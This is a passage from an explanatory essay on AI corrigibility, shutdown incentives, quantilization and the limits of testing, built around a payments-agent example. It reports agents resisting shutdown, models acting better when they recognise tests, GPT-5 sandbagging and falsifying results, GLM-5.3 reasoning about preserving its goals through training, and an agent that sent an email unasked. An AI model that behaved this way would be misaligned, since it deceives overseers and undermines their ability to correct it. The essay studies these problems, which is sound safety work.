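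Another reply to all of these objections is to train the agent to defer, rather than rely on it to reason its way to deference. *The Veto Variable* attributes to Paul Christiano the idea that rewarding deference and penalising shutdown avoidance during training could make the disposition stable. It is an open question whether the disposition would survive in situations unlike those in training, which is when the owner would most want to use the switch.

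### Corrigibility and indifference

In 2015 Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky set out what it would take for an agent to be corrigible. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five criteria:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It doesn't stop people from pressing the button.
3. It doesn't try to press the button itself or get others to press it.
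4. Any successors or sub-agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

None of these mentions uncertainty about what people want. A corrigible agent should shut down even if it is sure the person pressing the button is making a mistake.

Armstrong suggested a method called utility indifference in 2010. Suppose the payments agent expects a utility of 100 if it keeps running and 0 if the owner shuts it down. The designer adds a bonus of 100 for shutting down on command. The agent then expects 100 either way, so it has no reason to prevent a shutdown or to cause one.

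The balance has to be exact. With a bonus of 99, the agent would still gain from blocking the button, and with 101 it would try to get the owner to press it. The designer also has to adjust the bonus whenever the agent's prospects change. Even with the right bonus, the agent wouldn't spend a penny to repair a broken button, since it doesn't care whether the button works. Nayebi notes that indifference doesn't ensure that the agent is honest or that its successors inherit the indifference. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the most that Soares and colleagues achieved was an agent indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent also learns nothing when somebody presses the button, whereas the robot in the off-switch game treats the press as evidence that its action was bad.

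### Thornley's theorems

In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley asks how to design an agent that shuts down when a button is pressed, doesn't try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard, which cover a wider class of agents than expected-utility maximisers.

According to the first theorem, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and an agent that prefers it pressed will try to get it pressed. The conditions include that the agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and that the agent takes its own later choices into account. The second theorem suggests that any agent that distinguishes between outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have one of these preferences.

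The third theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up now to influence the button later. Suppose a shutdown a year from now would lose the agent 100 units of value. If the agent values each month at 99% of the month before, preventing the shutdown is worth up to about 89 units today. If it values each month at half the month before, that figure falls to about 0.02. The impatient agent would leave the button alone, but its disregard for later months would also make it bad at planning a year's timber orders.

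We can be sure that an agent won't interfere with its shutdown button only if we are sure that it breaks at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley proposes giving up the assumption that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes. Most people have no preference between two very different careers, and a small pay rise in one of them doesn't create a preference. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, as distinct from indifference, where even an extra penny for one option would create a preference.

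Thornley proposes that the agent have preferences only between futures in which it runs for the same length of time, and preferential gaps between futures of different lengths. It should also reject any option that does worse for some lengths and better for none. Suppose the payments agent would earn 5 if the owner shut it down after a month and 60 if it ran for a year, and thinks the two are equally likely. Disabling the button would cost it 1 and guarantee the year. An ordinary maximiser compares 59 with an average of 32.5 and disables the button. Thornley's agent compares 4 with 5 for the month and 59 with 60 for the year. Disabling the button is worse in both comparisons, so the agent doesn't do it.

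This works because the agent loses something by interfering with the button. If locking the owner out also sped up the agent's payments, the agent might earn 6 in a month and 61 in a year, and it would lock her out. Developers would also have to find a way to train these preferences into an agent and check that they had succeeded.

### Ranking safety above the task

Nayebi's design gives the agent five separate goals. In order of priority, it should wait for approval, keep the off switch working, tell the truth, avoid closing off future options, and do its task. In a strict ranking, no amount of a lower goal makes up for a loss on a higher one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues for utilities of this kind, which mathematicians call non-Archimedean. Nayebi gets a similar effect with ordinary weights by limiting how much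 the task can be worth.

For example, if the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the task is worth between −1 and 1, the agent scores +7 for waiting and −7 for acting without approval. If it waits but lies, does as much damage to future options as the scale allows and gets the worst task result, its total is 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. If it acts without approval and everything else goes perfectly, its total is −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, which is still lower, so the agent always waits.

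This holds however confident the agent is, however unreliable the human is, and whatever either of them knows privately, so it avoids the main objections to the off-switch game. But the agent never acts without approval. It could only advise the owner of the joinery firm, who would again have to approve sixty payments in five minutes. Nayebi proves that the arrangement benefits her if she stops every act that she expects to do more harm than shutting down. If she doesn't, the agent can be perfectly corrigible and still do harm. In Nayebi's example, the human approves every act, even though each is worth −2 and shutting down is worth −1.

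The guarantee is weaker when the agent makes a series of decisions. The proof then requires each safety margin to outweigh anything the agent might gain later by breaking the rule now. Let γ be the value the agent puts on a reward one step ahead, relative to the same reward now. Nayebi says that suitable weights exist if γ is below about 1/3, but the proof's conditions require γ to be below 1/11. The smallest margin must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of all the weights. That margin is less than the fourth weight, and the sum is more than four times the fourth weight, so γ must be below 1/9. The remaining conditions lower the limit to 1/11. At that limit, a reward two steps away counts for less than 1% of its value, so the agent is impatient, as Thornley's third theorem would lead one to expect. For higher values of γ, Nayebi proposes capping the rewards instead.

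Nayebi's promise that the owner benefits over many steps has a bigger problem. The promise requires the task's worst-case expected result to be at least as high as the highest result the model allows. That can be true only if every result is the highest allowed, and the formula then allows no error in what the agent has learned.

### Learning when to ask

Overman and Bayati want an agent that asks the human only when it needs to. At each step, the agent either goes ahead or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. She can correct the agent only if it asks and she is overseeing it.

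Their main theorem is that if the agent gains by going ahead when it could have asked, the human doesn't lose. The theorem assumes that each party's value is a shared function, Φ, plus a term that the party's own choices can't affect. So when the agent gains by going ahead, Φ must have risen. The human's value rises by the same amount, plus any change in her own term. The theorem also assumes that her term doesn't fall when the agent stops asking, so she can't be worse off.

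The theorem depends mainly on its first assumption, which already ties the agent's gains to the human's. The simplest way to satisfy it is to give both parties the same reward, but that makes the theorem trivial. Overman and Bayati treat their assumptions as specifications for a designer to meet, and they limit how much the human can lose if the designer misses slightly. If each party's reward differs from a shared one by at most κ, the human can lose at most 4κ/(1 − γ) when the agent goes ahead to its own advantage. With κ at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, that limit is 40, compared with a penalty of 50 for an unsafe step in one of their experiments.

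The shared reward in that experiment also falls by 0.1 when the agent asks and by 0.1 when the human oversees, and neither action achieves anything without the other. They can therefore get stuck at a dangerous step, with the agent going ahead and the human trusting it, because neither can improve the outcome alone. Overman and Bayati prove that whenever safety is possible, there is a safe arrangement that no safe change by one party alone would improve, but they don't prove that learning will find it.

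In one experiment, an agent moved through a grid world with lava, which it had not met in training. Its unsafe steps fell from about 15% to zero, even though the human could only substitute a random safe move. In a second experiment, two copies of a 30-billion-parameter language model learned to act as the agent and the human on office and household tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock. On 30 new tasks, the agent asked the "human" at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones. No person took part, and the set-up guaranteed a safe next step whenever the agent asked and the "human" oversaw. A real owner might be unavailable when the agent asks, or might approve access for the wrong guests.

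### Corrigibility as trust in the human

On Demski and colleagues' definition of trust, a corrigible agent would not prefer to modify the owner, so it has no wish to push her towards or away from the off switch. The off-switch game fits this reading well. The agent is now the trustor deciding whether to delegate to her, and she is reliable enough when *e* is below 0.46.

The definition also covers agents with no opinion of her judgement. An agent with a perfectly balanced bonus has no incentive to stop her from pressing the button, but it would have no incentive to stop a fraudster either. The robot in the off-switch game has a reason to prefer her decision to a stranger's because it trusts her judgement. This also makes its deference fragile, since it would end if the robot lost that trust.

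*Seeking Collaborators* points out that assistance games assume people know their own values. The owner may not know how much profit she would give up to keep an old supplier in business. The agent then learns less from her answer about what she would want on reflection, and if it thinks it can work that out better than she can, it has less reason to wait for her. Demski hopes to model agents that serve people who are still uncertain about their own values, and suspects that this would offer a clear solution to the corrigibility problem.

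## Does limiting how hard an agent optimises make it safer to trust?

If the owner of the joinery firm can't say exactly what she wants, she has to give the agent a simpler target, such as the amount it saves the firm each month. This may work well while the agent is looking for early-payment discounts. But not paying a supplier also saves money, and an agent that searches hard enough for savings may discover that option. According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks what you want tends to stop tracking it once you optimise for it. One possible remedy is an agent that doesn't try so hard to get the highest score.

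### Why the highest score disappoints

Suppose the agent is choosing a timber supplier and knows that the present supplier would save the firm £120. Each new supplier would save £100, but the agent's estimate for each is £50 too high or £50 too low, with equal odds. With one new supplier, the agent wrongly switches half the time and saves £110 on average. With ten, the chance that at least one estimate is £150 is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%, so the agent almost always switches, expecting to save £150 but saving £100. No single estimate is biased, but having more options makes the agent's choice worse because it picks the highest estimate, which is almost always too high.

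Demski and Garrabrant call this regressional Goodhart and consider it the easiest form to deal with. An agent that knew how its errors arose would value every new supplier at £100, whatever the estimate, and stay with its current one. But this correction often takes too much computation, and it is only as good as the agent's assumptions about its errors.

In extremal Goodhart, a hard search leads to unusual options where the measure no longer works. For example, larger discounts save the firm more on ordinary bills, but an invoice offering 60% off is probably a forgery. In causal Goodhart, the measure is correlated with the goal, but changing the measure doesn't change the goal, as when somebody carries an umbrella to make it rain. In adversarial Goodhart, somebody exploits the measure, as a fraudster might after learning that the agent favours discounts. Demski and Garrabrant warn that the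 measure may show no sign of failing until the search is strong enough, so a trial with a weaker agent could be misleading.

### Choosing at random from the best acts

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces, is a compromise between imitating people and maximising. It needs a base distribution γ, which might give the probability that a trusted person would choose each act. The agent ranks the acts by expected utility, keeps the top fraction *q* of the distribution, and picks at random from those, in proportion to γ. An act in the top fraction therefore becomes 1/*q* times as likely as before, and the rest have no chance. If P(*a*) is the probability that the quantilizer picks act *a*, then

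P(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be any harm from the act that the agent's utility function leaves out, where *c*(*a*) is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all acts gives

E_P[*c*] ≤ E_γ[*c*]/*q*.

Suppose the trusted person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, and *q* is 1%. The quantilizer's chance is then at most one in ten thousand, and reaches that only if every disastrous act is in the top 1%. A maximiser would be certain to cause a disaster if a disastrous act had the highest score. The designer doesn't need to know which acts are disastrous, only how often they occur under γ.

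No method with the same protection gets a higher expected utility than a quantilizer. If a method made some act more than 1/*q* times as likely as it is under γ, it would break the limit whenever that act carried all the hidden harm. The most a method can do within the limit is make the best acts 1/*q* times as likely as they are under γ, which is what a quantilizer does.

The owner still has to choose *q*. Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* calculates the result a quantilizer can guarantee as its expected score minus the largest hidden cost the limit allows. Suppose scores under γ are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the hidden cost averages 0.5.

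| *q* | Expected score | Largest expected hidden cost | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 50 | 0.5 | 49.5 |
| 10% | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| 1% | 99.5 | 50 | 49.5 |
| 0.1% | 99.95 | 500 | −400.05 |

The best choice is 10%. But an owner who sees only the scores has reason to keep lowering *q*, because the score keeps rising even as the guarantee weakens sharply. She would need to know the average hidden cost to choose well, and that is hard to estimate because nobody has thought to measure it. *MONA* (2025), which proposes a different way to stop AI systems from exploiting their reward, similarly notes that an overseer who can't detect the exploitation will find it hard to judge how strongly to restrain the system.

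Carey also points out that the guarantee requires hidden effects to be harmful or neutral. Suppose half of the owner's ordinary acts have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half have a hidden harm of 100, so the effects cancel out. The quantilizer's top 10% might contain only harmful acts. The guarantee's limit on harm would still hold, but the hidden benefits would be gone. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee. But if the harm any act can do has a fixed limit, the agent may as well maximise.

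*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) applies the idea to an agent that sees a false reward in some states. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent picks at random from the *n* states where the reward it sees is at least δ. If *k* of these states are corrupt and truly worth nothing, its average true reward is at least δ(1 − *k*/*n*). With δ at 0.8 and 5 corrupt states out of 100, this minimum is 0.76. A maximiser would go to the state showing the highest reward, which might be corrupt and worth nothing. In a small simulated world with one corrupt square, quantilizing agents earned more true reward than a maximiser. But if only corrupt states reach the threshold, *k* equals *n* and the guaranteed minimum is zero.

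### Many decisions

A one-in-ten-thousand risk of disaster adds up if the agent takes it with every payment. Over 10,000 independent payments, the chance of at least one disaster could reach 63%, compared with 1% for the trusted person.

The risk can grow much faster when the harm comes from a combination of acts. Suppose a thief can empty the firm's account only if the agent adds a certain payee, raises the payment limit and then sends the money. If the trusted person has an independent 1% chance of taking each step, the chance that they take all three is one in a million. But if each step scores highest when it comes up, an agent that quantilizes each decision separately at 1% will certainly take all three.

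The agent could avoid this by ranking whole sequences of acts and picking from the top 1% of those, which brings the limit back to one in ten thousand. It would perform worse, since it could no longer pick from the best 1% at every step. The number of possible sequences also grows exponentially, as *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* points out, so a simple search through them soon becomes impossible. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* gives a method for repeated decisions that is not fundamentally harder to compute than ordinary maximising. However, it assumes that harms are independent in a certain sense, and in the theft no step does harm without the others.

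### A distribution worth trusting

All these limits are relative to γ, and Demski and Garrabrant ask where a trusted distribution would come from. The owner's past decisions are an obvious source. But an agent can't pick an act with no probability under γ, so if γ includes only what she has already done, the agent will never find a better way of doing things. Widening γ to include new ideas also brings in untested acts.

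In practice the agent would use a prediction of what she would do. Suppose she would never send her customer list to a competitor. Data on 10,000 of her decisions isn't enough to rule this out, so a model trained on it might give sending the list a probability of one in 10,000. A quantilizer with *q* at 1% could then send the list one time in a hundred.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues found a related problem with how developers train language models (*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, 2024). Developers reward the model for good answers but penalise it for moving away from a purely predictive base policy. The best policy then makes each act's probability proportional to γ(*a*)e^(*U*(*a*)/λ), where γ(*a*) is the act's probability under the base policy, *U*(*a*) is its reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Unlike a quantilizer's rule, this puts no cap on how much more likely an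 act can become. For example, an act with a base probability of one in a million becomes 99.8% likely if its reward is 20λ higher than every other act's.

Cohen and colleagues prove that when the base policy is a Bayesian prediction of what a trusted person would do, the penalty can't reliably control an advanced agent. The systems they had in 2024 were too weak to show exactly this failure, but an experiment with a language model gave some evidence that the result matters in practice. They propose replacing the principle "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", so that doubt about whether the trusted person would do something counts against doing it.

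### Aiming for a target

An agent might also stop searching once a result is good enough, which Herbert Simon called satisficing. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple rule for doing this. The agent subtracts the acceptable level from each option's result, multiplies the difference by that option's share of past trials, and picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the acceptable level is a saving of £100, and the agent has used supplier A 80% of the time and supplier B 20%. If both save £90, A scores 0.8 × −10 = −8 and B scores −2, so the agent tries B, which it knows less about. If both save £110, A scores 8 and B scores 2, so it stays with A.

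This describes how an agent might search, but it doesn't make extreme results unacceptable. A satisficer that needs to save at least £500 would also accept a plan that saves £50,000 by paying nobody. Jobst Heitzig and collaborators instead give the agent a target that it can overshoot as well as miss. In *Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm*, the agent tries to make the expected total of some quantity equal to a given number. Their example is a household robot that should buy 2.5 apples on average. It can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives in time two-thirds of the time, or stay at home. The market sells apples in packs of three, and the robot can buy one or two packs. The algorithm has four steps:

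1. For each act, calculate the lowest and highest expected totals that are still possible after it. These are 3 and 6 for walking, 2 and 4 for the bus, and 0 for staying at home.
2. Give each act its own target, which is the point in its range closest to 2.5. The targets are 3 for walking, 2.5 for the bus and 0 for staying.
3. Choose one act with a target at or below 2.5 and one with a target at or above it, and randomise so that the average is 2.5. If the robot chooses walking and staying, it walks with probability 5/6.
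4. After the act, set a new target at the same relative position in the new range. If the robot took the bus, its target was a quarter of the way from 2 to 4. At the market the range is 3 to 6, so the new target is 3.75. If it missed the market, the target is 0.

The bus also gives the right average, because 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5. Heitzig and collaborators prove that the algorithm meets its target on average whenever the agent's model of the world is correct and the target is possible.

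Meeting a target on average doesn't make an agent safe. They point out that an agent asked to restore the Earth's temperature could meet the target on average by randomising between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm can choose less extreme actions, but something else has to make it do so.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities and a range of acceptable results, such as ten pieces of fruit for at most €1 each. With two quantities, the agent first finds three policies whose expected results form a triangle around an acceptable point. It then adjusts its target at each step so that the target stays within the corresponding triangle. There are usually many ways to do this, so the agent can choose safer actions. The proposed safety criteria include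 avoiding states from which the agent could make the future very unpredictable and staying close to a default policy. Dima and colleagues advise against fully optimising these criteria, since that could bring back the original problem.

The guarantee still requires an accurate model, and it covers only environments with finitely many states, none of which can recur. In numerical experiments on randomly generated environments, the computation needed to find suitable policies seemed to grow in proportion to the number of quantities. The experiments did not test whether the agent would do less damage than a maximiser.

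### Would the limit last?

Even if a limit works, the agent may not keep it. In the earlier example, a quantilizer with *q* at 10% expects a score of 95, while a maximiser would get almost 100, so replacing itself with a maximiser is an improvement by the quantilizer's own utility function. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* explains that, in general, a random mixture of acts is never better than the best act in it under an ordinary utility function. Demski and Garrabrant therefore doubt that quantilization tiles, since a quantilizer has no special reason to build successors that quantilize.

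Satisficers have a similar problem, because building a maximiser is a very effective way to get a good enough result. An agent with an exact target has no reason to build a successor that maximises the total, but it might build one that does everything possible to hit the target. *Aspiration-based designs 1* places the problem of agents getting others to maximise outside the project's scope.

Taylor answers that a quantilizer doesn't take every opportunity to raise its score. It will hand over to a maximiser only if it picks that act, which is unlikely if the act is rare under γ. With a base probability of one in a million and *q* at 10%, the chance is at most one in 100,000. But suppose 2% of the owner's ordinary decisions involve installing software that finds the cheapest option. If these decisions all score in the top 10%, they make up a fifth of it, and they could fill the top 1%. The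 agent also gets another chance to pick one each time it makes a decision.

Demski calls softly optimising an imperfect measure "a critical safety tool" in *Seeking Collaborators*, and suggests that infra-Bayesianism could help make quantilizer-like strategies tile. An infra-Bayesian agent considers a set of possibilities without assigning probabilities to them, and plans for the worst one. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* applies this to goals. The agent has a utility function *U* but suspects that it is wrong, so it considers every function *V* that satisfies

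E_γ[|*U* − *V*|] ≤ ε,

and judges each way of choosing by its expected result under the worst such *V*. With ε at 0.5, this gives exactly the last column of the table. Quantilizing at 10% is worth 90. Always picking the best of 1,000 equally likely acts is worth about −400, because all the error might be in that one act. The agent now randomises because it considers this the best thing to do, so it doesn't want to become a maximiser.

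The assumption about errors determines how cautious the agent is. If it limits the average squared error, the agent ignores acts that score below a threshold and favours the highest-scoring of the rest. If it sets the same limit on every act's error, the agent chooses the highest-scoring act.

The post also proves that an agent can update such a goal as it learns without ever expecting to do better by switching to another. But the update depends on what the agent would have done in situations that didn't arise. Suppose one of the possible goals gives great weight to treating suppliers well, and the agent would have treated them generously if timber prices had fallen. When prices rise instead, it may treat them badly, because its whole plan, including what it would have done if prices had fallen, already satisfies that goal well enough.

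This is a better answer than assuming that maximisers are bizarre, since it gives the agent a positive reason to keep its limit. But it protects the owner only if the error really is within the assumed limit. If it is, any act that would install a very harmful maximiser must already be rare under γ, so a single choice by an ordinary quantilizer would be fairly safe too. If the true error is larger than ε, the agent may keep quantilizing indefinitely without protecting her. Demski and colleagues' 2025 tiling theorems don't settle the matter, because they are about agents that maximise expected utility.

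## How much can tests and a good record tell you?

The examples so far have included figures for how likely an agent is to make mistakes or to have the wrong goals. The owner of the joinery firm would have to estimate these figures herself, mostly from how the agent has behaved in tests and at work. Suppose it has now made 720 payments, a year's worth, without a serious mistake.

### Counting clean trials

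If each payment has the same independent probability *p* of going seriously wrong, the probability that *n* payments all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, and lower when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 3/*n* a 95% upper bound on *p* when all *n* payments have gone well. The owner's 720 payments give a bound of 1 in 240. To lower the bound to one in a million, she would need three million payments to go well in a row, which would take more than 4,000 years at her current rate.

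Whether 1 in 240 is good enough depends on how much a mistake can cost. If the agent can empty an account holding £40,000, her record is consistent with an expected loss of £167 per payment. Another clean year would halve that figure, while capping each mistake at £500 would immediately cut it to about £2.

Engineers who write software for aircraft faced the same limit decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a control system that may fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour missions. A system that just met this requirement would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, on average before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies side by side until one failed would still take about 114 years on average.

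Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't solve this problem. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli discuss, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on 0.08% after its sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explain in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, so each later repair takes longer and achieves less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so a record from before the repair doesn't fully apply afterwards.

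Littlewood and Strigini also calculate what someone should believe after a clean run. If you start with no idea how often a system fails and then see it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another *t* hours is

*t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*).

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is 1/2. By this calculation, the owner's clean year gives her only even odds of a second one. She can be more confident if she had good reasons to trust the agent beforehand, but then most of her confidence comes from those reasons. Somebody who tests a system for a thousand hours and concludes that it will probably run for a million without failing must have more or less believed this before the test.

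One such reason might be the vendor's history. If the vendor's last eight agents were all sound, and the owner knew nothing else about its methods, the same kind of calculation gives the ninth a 9/10 probability of being sound. That assumes the ninth is like the others, but Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

The owner could also have a second agent check the first, but this helps less if both tend to miss the same forged invoices. Littlewood and Strigini report that programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Suppose 2% of forgeries are hard to spot, and each agent misses half of those and catches the rest. Each agent then misses 1% of forgeries overall, and 0.5% get past both. That is fifty times the 0.01% that would get past both if their mistakes were independent.

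Testing is more practical when a system makes few decisions and each test is quick. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a system received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, testing to the one-in-a-billion standard would take 16 days. The payments agent is closer to this case than a flight controller is. To show that it has less than a 1% chance of a serious mistake in a year, the owner needs about 216,000 clean trials. That is 300 years of real payments, but only 60 hours of simulated invoices at one per second. The simulated invoices would have to resemble the ones she will receive, including those from fraudsters who have studied the agent. The agent would also have to treat simulated invoices as it treats real ones.

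### When the agent can recognise a test

A flight controller doesn't behave better because somebody is testing it. An agent with goals of its own might, if it expects that passing the test will get it more access. Suppose the owner thinks there is a 5% chance that her agent has a dangerous goal. A sound agent always passes her tests, and a dangerous one gives itself away in each test with probability *d*. After *n* passes, the probability that it is dangerous is

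0.05(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [0.05(1 − *d*)ⁿ + 0.95].

If *d* is zero, she learns nothing from the tests, however many she runs. The table compares this case with one where *d* is 1% and one where she thinks zero and 1% are equally likely.

| Tests passed | Danger never shows in tests | 1% chance of showing in each test | Either, with equal odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 100 | 5% | 1.9% | 3.5% |
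| 300 | 5% | 0.26% | 2.7% |
| 1,000 | 5% | under 0.001% | 2.6% |

In an earlier example, a misaligned agent could do serious harm if the principal delegated to it, so she was right to delegate only if the probability of misalignment was below about 2.75%. A hundred passes are enough if she knows that *d* is 1%. If *d* might be zero, she needs about 260, and no number of passes brings the probability below 2.56%. After 260 passes, nearly all the remaining risk comes from agents that her tests can't detect, so she would do better to look for a different kind of evidence.

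A perfect score can even be a bad sign. Suppose a sound agent makes a mistake in 1% of tests, while a dangerous agent takes extra care when tested and makes none. A sound agent would then complete 100 tests without a mistake only 37% of the time. If the initial probability that an agent is dangerous is 5%, a flawless result raises it to about 12.6%.

### What recent models have done

There is evidence that some AI models can tell when people are testing them. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of behavioural alignment tests. This makes a falling rate of bad behaviour in tests hard to interpret. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 20% of tests, it misbehaves in 8% of all tests. If its successor recognises 90%, the successor misbehaves in only 1%, although it behaves no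 better in real use.

*Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* (Apollo Research, 2025) found that GPT-5 deceived people less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3. It still sometimes falsified measurements, broke explicit promises, or deliberately did badly on a test to avoid losing capabilities. Its deceptive behaviour also depended significantly on the goals in its instructions, so tests under one set of instructions may be a poor guide to its behaviour under another.

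A model could also consider how its behaviour during training will affect what it later becomes. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research reported in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* that GLM-5.3 occasionally did this without prompting, in tests that didn't mention training or future models. For example, it sometimes reasoned that misbehaving now could make similar misbehaviour more likely later, and took this into account when deciding what to do. The researchers think this reasoning probably developed from the model's attempts to work out what training would reward.

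GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. But a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that training didn't change its goals, and then pursue them. Højmark and Newman therefore want researchers to look for such reasoning throughout training, not only in the finished model.

Someone who saw only GLM-5.3's actions would not have known about this reasoning. The finding makes it harder to assume that *d* is well above zero, though it isn't evidence that the model has hidden bad goals from its developers.

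An agent that behaves better on average can still be more dangerous. Yalvaçer recounts in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Claude Mythos Preview was Anthropic's best-aligned model on every measure the company had reported, yet Anthropic said it posed the greatest alignment risk of any Claude model. It rarely misbehaved, but when it did, it could be very capable and reckless. If serious misbehaviour falls from one task in 1,000 to one in 10,000, but the cost of each incident rises from £1,000 to £50,000, the expected loss per task rises from £1 to £5.

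In *Claude Mythos*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Nate Soares, who objects to calling the model well aligned at all. Soares argues that the model's visible strategic thinking about unwanted actions was a warning sign, and that Anthropic had only superficially trained it away. If Soares is right, the better scores came partly from making *d* smaller.

### Looking inside the agent

Inspecting a model's internal workings could reveal a problem that its behaviour doesn't. According to Yalvaçer, Anthropic looked for internal signs that Mythos Preview recognised a test even when it didn't say so, then studied whether suppressing those signs changed its behaviour. If a model behaves worse when it can no longer tell that it is being tested, its ordinary test results overstated how well it behaves. But interfering with a model may change its behaviour for other reasons, so researchers also need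 to test the effect of an equally large change that has nothing to do with recognising tests.

Suppose an inspection raises an alarm for 60% of dangerous agents and 5% of sound ones. If the owner starts with a 5% credence that her agent is dangerous and the inspection raises no alarm, her credence should fall to

0.05 × 0.4 / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.02/0.9225, or about 2.2%.

This is below the 2.75% limit. Ordinary tests could not lower her credence to that limit, however many she ran, if the danger never showed in them. An alarm would raise her credence to about 39%. Repeating the inspection would help little, though, because if it misses an agent once, it will probably miss that agent again.

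She also needs to know where the 60% comes from. Researchers can measure it on models they deliberately gave a bad goal, but a goal that arose by accident might look different inside the model. And if developers keep retraining a model until the alarm stops, they may only teach it bad goals in a form the inspection can't detect.

### Setting a threshold for each act

The owner doesn't have to decide whether she trusts the agent in general. Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a "delegation envelope", the set of acts that an agent may take without asking. An act must meet four conditions. For a payment, the agent must be paying the bill that the owner meant, relying on records she accepts, using a method she allows, and acting within its authority. The envelope is

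*D* = {*a* : Pr(*a* meets all four conditions) ≥ α(R(*a*))},

where R(*a*) is the severity of the act and α is a required level of confidence that never falls as severity rises. Because all four conditions must hold together, the requirement is stricter than it looks. If the agent is 98% confident of each one, and they are independent, it is only 92% confident of all four.

In their main example, an agent rebooks an employee's travel. It may act alone on domestic trips if the cabin stays the same and the fare rises by no more than 200, but it has to ask before rebooking an international trip. People set these limits in advance, whereas the robot in the off-switch game works out for itself when waiting is worthwhile.

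Armesto and Kolb don't say how to choose α, but one way is to use expected utility. If a correct act gains *G* and a wrong one loses *L*, compared with doing nothing, the act is worth taking when the probability that it is correct is at least *L*/(*G* + *L*). Paying the doubtful timber invoice would either gain £80 or lose £3,920, so the threshold is 3,920/4,000, or 98%, as before. If the bank would refund £3,600 of a fraudulent payment, the loss would be £320 and the threshold would fall to 80%.

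Armesto and Kolb also note that a series of permitted acts can add up to a forbidden one. A firm might let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but forbid her to do both for the same payment. The envelope therefore needs rules about sequences too, such as one that stops the agent from adding a payee and paying it on the same day.

Armesto and Kolb have not tested their framework in use. Its main weakness is that the probability on the left of the formula can't be trusted if it comes from the agent itself. The earlier agent that caught 80% of forged invoices but was certain it caught them all would put nearly every invoice inside its own envelope. An agent with bad goals could report whatever figure α required. The owner therefore has to get the probability from a source the agent doesn't control, such as an independent check of its past decisions.

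### Good results that nobody authorised

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) suggests that people already draw this kind of boundary. In the study, 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, a general-purpose AI agent, for five everyday tasks. After each task, they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on several scales, including how successful it had been, how much they trusted it, and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

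| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline in a folder of files | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without asking for confirmation. One had told it to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have let a person review the email first. Most thought the email itself was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this "delegation regret", which is regret that the agent went beyond what one would have authorised, even though it did the task well. It was milder in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had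 saved a file without telling them.

The researchers had rated the assignment check as the highest-stakes task, yet the students were happy for the agent to do it without asking. They could check its answer before submitting anything, but nobody could take back the email. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks also differed in other ways, so the study can't show that this difference was decisive. The email task also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result.

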